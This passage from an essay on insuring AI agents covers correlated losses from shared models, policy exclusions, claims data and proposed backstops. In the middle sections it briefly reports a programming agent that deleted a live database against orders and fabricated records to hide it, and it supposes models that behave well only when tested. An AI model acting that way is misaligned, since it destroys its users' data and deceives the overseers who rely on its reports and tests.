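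Suppose an underwriter insures the example firm's 150 agents on model A. It would pay $20,500 per agent if the model failed, so at a PD of 0.04% the fair premium for each agent is $8.20 a year. The underwriter collects $1,230 a year in total but pays out $3,075,000 if model A fails, which is 2,500 years of premiums. If it insures a thousand such firms, it collects $1.23 million a year and could owe about $3.1 billion at once. The underwriter then holds a thousand times the concentration that worried the firm. Selling more of these policies doesn't diversify the risk, just as adding agents to a fleet can't remove a common shock.

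Collateral gives some protection because providers lock it up before each job, so it is still there when jobs fail together. At the 10% rate in Andy's example, it would cover a fifth of the underwriter's loss on model A. Full collateral would cover all of it, but few providers would set aside as much money as their customers hand over.

The underwriter could also limit its total coverage for agents that run on the same model, as a bank limits its loans to one borrower. To do so, it has to know which model each agent runs on. No message in the Agentic Risk Standard has a required field for this, though an underwriter could refuse to quote without the information.

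### Cover that insurers never priced

Ordinary insurers already hold this kind of exposure, mostly without having chosen it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the insurance broker Aon that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026 was in "silent coverage", where a policy neither includes nor excludes AI. The insurer may then have to pay for a loss it never priced. Most of the exposure is in policies for cyberattacks, professional mistakes, general liability and the liability of company directors.

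The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents. The other authors include staff of the insurers QBE and Generali, and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, though being listed doesn't mean they endorse every claim. Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that some people in the industry think the warnings are overstated and note that AIUC gains if specialist cover grows. The 90% figure is a share, so it doesn't show how large the exposure is. But established insurers with no stake in AIUC are acting as if the problem is real.

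Since 1 January 2026, American insurers have been able to exclude generative AI from general liability policies by adding a standard clause from the Insurance Services Office, which writes policy wording for much of the industry. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that more than 60 property and casualty insurers applied to exclude AI from policies in 2026, and that state regulators approved over 80% of insurers' requests. W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim that involves "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a policyholder could lose its cover if a plaintiff merely alleged that AI was used. Some insurers may never use their exclusions, and AIG said it had no current plans to.

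The standard clause defines generative AI as a system that is trained on data and can create content or responses. This definition covers both a program that draws pictures and an agent that can wire money, although the agent has far more authority. Trout and colleagues suggest that policies that do cover AI should distinguish between the two.

### What the claims show

CSIS cites an estimate of about 800 consumer lawsuits over AI against American businesses in 2025, up 140% in a year. In a 2026 survey by the broker Gallagher, one in five insurance professionals said their clients had already suffered losses linked to AI, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026).

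The amounts vary enormously:

| Case | Amount |
|---|---|
| Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy | 812 Canadian dollars |
| Criminals used a deepfake of executives to deceive the engineering firm Arup | $25 million |
| A solar company sued Google over false statements in AI search results | $110 million claimed |
| Anthropic settled a copyright case | $1.5 billion |

CSIS uses these cases to argue that AI has no stable average loss from which to set a premium. But they are poor evidence about delegated authority, because none of them involved an agent misusing authority its user had given it. Arup lost money when an employee believed a fake video call, and the copyright case concerned how Anthropic had obtained books.

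Two other cases come closer. Trout and colleagues describe a Replit programming agent that deleted a live database despite orders to make no changes, then invented about 4,000 records to cover it up. An agent called OpenClaw deleted the inbox of a director at Meta. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The new liability surface of AI agents* notes that it was hard to reconstruct what the agent had done and why, because its actions were poorly recorded and it doesn't always behave the same way twice. Both accounts show that such losses happen, but neither gives the cost of the damage, so an underwriter couldn't use them to set a premium.

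AI incidents may be becoming rarer relative to use. Trout and colleagues found that an index of incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while an index of use grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. They consider the data too noisy for firm conclusions, and the incident index mixes lawsuits, press reports and content that developers removed. They also think the worst incidents are getting worse. If so, the average loss could fall while an insurer's worst year becomes more expensive.

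### What a firm can buy

Some insurers have begun to cover AI explicitly. CFC added AI cover to seven kinds of policy in June 2026. Munich Re did its own evaluation of an AI tool for screening mortgages and insures the tool's performance. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* lists two specialists, Armilla and Testudo. Armilla's policies require continuing checks on the quality of the model. Testudo launched in January 2026 to insure larger companies against lawsuits over generative AI.

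AI-specific policies pay up to about $50 million. AI developers can buy more cover than that, but still less than they need. OpenAI reportedly had cover of up to $300 million in late 2025, a fifth of what Anthropic paid to settle its copyright case.

A $50 million limit is well above the $8.2 million EAD of the example firm's whole fleet, but exclusions could still leave the firm with a large uninsured loss. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses from failures of the underlying model, such as outages and defects that affect every user, because these could hit thousands of policyholders at once. That would exclude the firm's $3,075,000 loss from a failure of model A. Its insurance would then cover only agents that fail separately, which would cost the firm no more than $41,000 in 999 years out of 1,000, an amount it could easily pay itself.

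It couldn't recover much from the model's developer either. According to CSIS, OpenAI's standard terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and other developers offer similar terms. A firm that pays $1,000 a year for each of 150 agents could recover at most $150,000, or about 5% of its loss.

Excluding the model's failures is also hard in practice. If an agent sends money to the wrong account, the cause could be the model or the instructions the firm gave it. Trout and colleagues suggest that investigators run the same request through the model without the firm's own software to see whether it makes the same mistake. This check requires detailed logs, and it could fail to reproduce misconduct by a model that behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

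Insurers and policyholders may also dispute whether many losses count as one. Suppose the example firm's policy covered model failures, with a limit of $1 million for each event and a deductible of $25,000, the part of each loss that the firm pays itself. If the failure of 150 agents counts as one event, the insurer pays $1 million. If it counts as 150 events of $20,500 each, every loss is below the deductible and the insurer pays nothing. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers was one event or two. Trout and colleagues want policies to state in advance whether, for instance, errors from one bad dataset count as a single loss.

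### From hurricanes to models

Insurers have long dealt with losses that arrive together. A company that insures houses in Florida can't treat the risks to them as independent, because one hurricane may damage thousands. It simulates many possible storms, works out what it would pay on every policy in each, and estimates, for example, the loss it would expect to exceed only once in 250 years. It compares this figure with its capital and the reinsurance (insurance for insurers) it has bought. If the figure is too high, it can stop insuring more houses on the coast or lower the maximum it will pay on each.

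Insurers do much the same for cloud computing failures, where customers share a supplier rather than the risk of a storm. They choose a scenario, such as a long outage at one of the three largest cloud companies, and add up what they would owe all the customers that depend on it. Many policies also have an aggregate limit, which caps the total the insurer will pay each customer in a year.

The broker Gallagher Re has warned reinsurers to expect something similar from AI. In a white paper quoted by the Royal Gazette, it wrote that a flaw in one widely used model "could trigger claims across thousands of unrelated policyholders simultaneously". Trout and colleagues say that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for over 80% of business use of such models.

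Limits carry over to AI fairly easily. Suppose an insurer sells the example firm a policy that covers a total of up to $1 million in losses from model failures. A failure of model A would cost the firm more than that, so the insurer would pay the full $1 million. If the insurer can afford to lose $100 million in one event, it can insure up to 100 such firms that depend on model A. Like the large-exposure limit, this calculation doesn't require a PD.

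But insurers often don't know which models their customers use. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriters at Lloyd's of London, surveyed 144 people in the market in 2025 and found that insurers collect little data on customers' use of AI. Even knowing a customer's own model may not be enough, since the customer's suppliers may use others. Trout and colleagues want insurers to map these dependencies and point out that nobody currently does so systematically.

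Estimates of the once-in-250-years loss work poorly for AI agents. If model A fails once in 2,500 years, the insurer's 250-year loss from it is zero. VaR is misleading for shared models for the same reason. European rules set insurers' capital by a 200-year loss, so they would also leave out this loss, but a scenario that assumes the failure happens would include it.

AI agent risk is also harder to diversify. An insurer can balance houses in Florida with houses in Japan because no storm hits both. Insuring customers who use different AI models offers less protection, because the models may share flaws.

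Cloud outages are the nearest precedent. One at a major technology provider in November 2025 cost an estimated $5 billion to $15 billion, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*. An outage is obvious, however, and most of the damage stops when the service returns. The researcher Tom Johansmeyer, cited in Actuarial Review, argues that cyber losses have a lower ceiling than other widespread disasters because people can reverse them. Some agent actions, such as leaking medical records, are irreversible, and misaligned agents could do harm for months before anyone noticed. Trout and colleagues argue that because companies replace AI systems so often, a hidden flaw has less time to build up losses than, say, a toxic building material.

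They also think that insurers can price such risks with little data, and their best evidence is nuclear power. Early insurers of American reactors estimated one serious accident in about 400 reactor-years, while a government report estimated one in 20,000. The insurers turned out to be roughly right, which supports relying on judgement when data are scarce. But reactors mostly fail one at a time, so a hundred of them provide a hundred reactor-years of evidence every year. A hundred firms that share an AI model provide less evidence because one fault can affect them all. The insurers' engineers could also inspect each reactor.

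To set a premium for AI, Trout and colleagues would multiply the severity of a failure by its probability and the amount of use, much as banks calculate expected loss. They would then adjust for the type of system and the industry, and add a charge for losses that could occur together. Tests under realistic conditions would supply the probability, and deliberate attempts to break the system would show how severe a failure could be. This should work tolerably for unintentional errors, but a misaligned model that recognised the tests could behave well during them and lower its user's premium. Trout and colleagues admit that the charge for losses that occur together is the most uncertain part of the premium.

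### A shared record of incidents

CSIS fears that insurers' retreat will slow AI adoption, because many companies won't do anything they can't insure. This may overstate the effect, since large firms often bear their own risks, and the example firm could absorb the loss of its whole fleet. The concern applies more to small firms and to those whose customers or lenders require insurance.

CSIS's cheapest proposal is an incident database at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. It would be modelled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets people in aviation report mistakes and near-accidents voluntarily and anonymously. CSIS argues that its other proposals depend on this one, because insurers can't set prices without knowing how often losses happen and how large they are. It also wants governments to license independent organisations to verify how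 companies use AI, so that insurers don't have to rely on customers' own accounts.

Trout and colleagues support voluntary anonymous reports but would make companies disclose severe incidents. They doubt that developers will volunteer near-misses that could hurt their reputation, and they cite evidence that insurers have sometimes helped clients hide damaging findings to protect against lawsuits. Anaesthesia is a more encouraging example. American insurers and anaesthetists began to pool malpractice claims after premiums rose in the 1970s, and used them to work out safer practices. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients to 1 in 100,000 by the 1990s, and many doctors credit the project with part of the improvement.

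A database of agent failures could quickly build a useful record of wrong payments and deleted files, which happen one at a time, like anaesthetists' mistakes. It could not do this for the failure of a shared model, which would affect many users at once. If every report must include enough detail to set a premium, the work may deter small firms from reporting.

### A government backstop

For losses too large for any insurer, CSIS wants Congress to prepare, in stages, a federal backstop modelled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. As Trout and colleagues describe that law, private insurers pay roughly the first $500 million of the cost of a nuclear accident, the operators of all the country's reactors together pay about the next $13 billion, and the government handles anything beyond that.

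The argument for arranging this in advance comes from the terrorism insurance market. After the 2001 attacks, insurers withdrew cover for terrorism, which held up large building projects and grounded aircraft until the government stepped in. Trout and colleagues fear a repeat, in which an AI disaster causes about $100 billion of direct damage and a sudden loss of insurance and confidence then causes trillions in lost output. They give no probability for this scenario.

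A backstop could also encourage the risks it covers, because developers and insurers have less reason to prevent the worst losses if the government pays for them. How serious this is depends on the backstop's design. CSIS cites both Price-Anderson and the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 as models. Trout and colleagues regard the terrorism scheme as a plain subsidy and cite evidence that it made companies less careful. Under Price-Anderson, the nuclear industry pays before taxpayers do, and the government has made a small profit so far.

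CSIS acknowledges that Price-Anderson is a narrow instrument. It covers about a hundred reactors in known places under one regulator, while thousands of unrelated companies use the same AI models for purposes from hiring to medicine. A backstop for AI would first need a definition of which losses count as an AI disaster, and that would take lawyers years.

The industry's layer may be the hardest part to copy. It works for reactors because an accident at one leaves dozens of other operators able to pay. With three developers supplying most of the AI market, if one failed, the other two could be in trouble themselves, either because their models shared the flaw or because their customers stopped trusting AI. Trout and colleagues suggest that the developers insure one another through a jointly owned company, as nuclear operators do, but this has the same weakness. Chatwell proposes that each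 developer set aside reserves in advance, which would at least still be available if the whole industry had a bad year. Without them, most of the cost would pass to the government.
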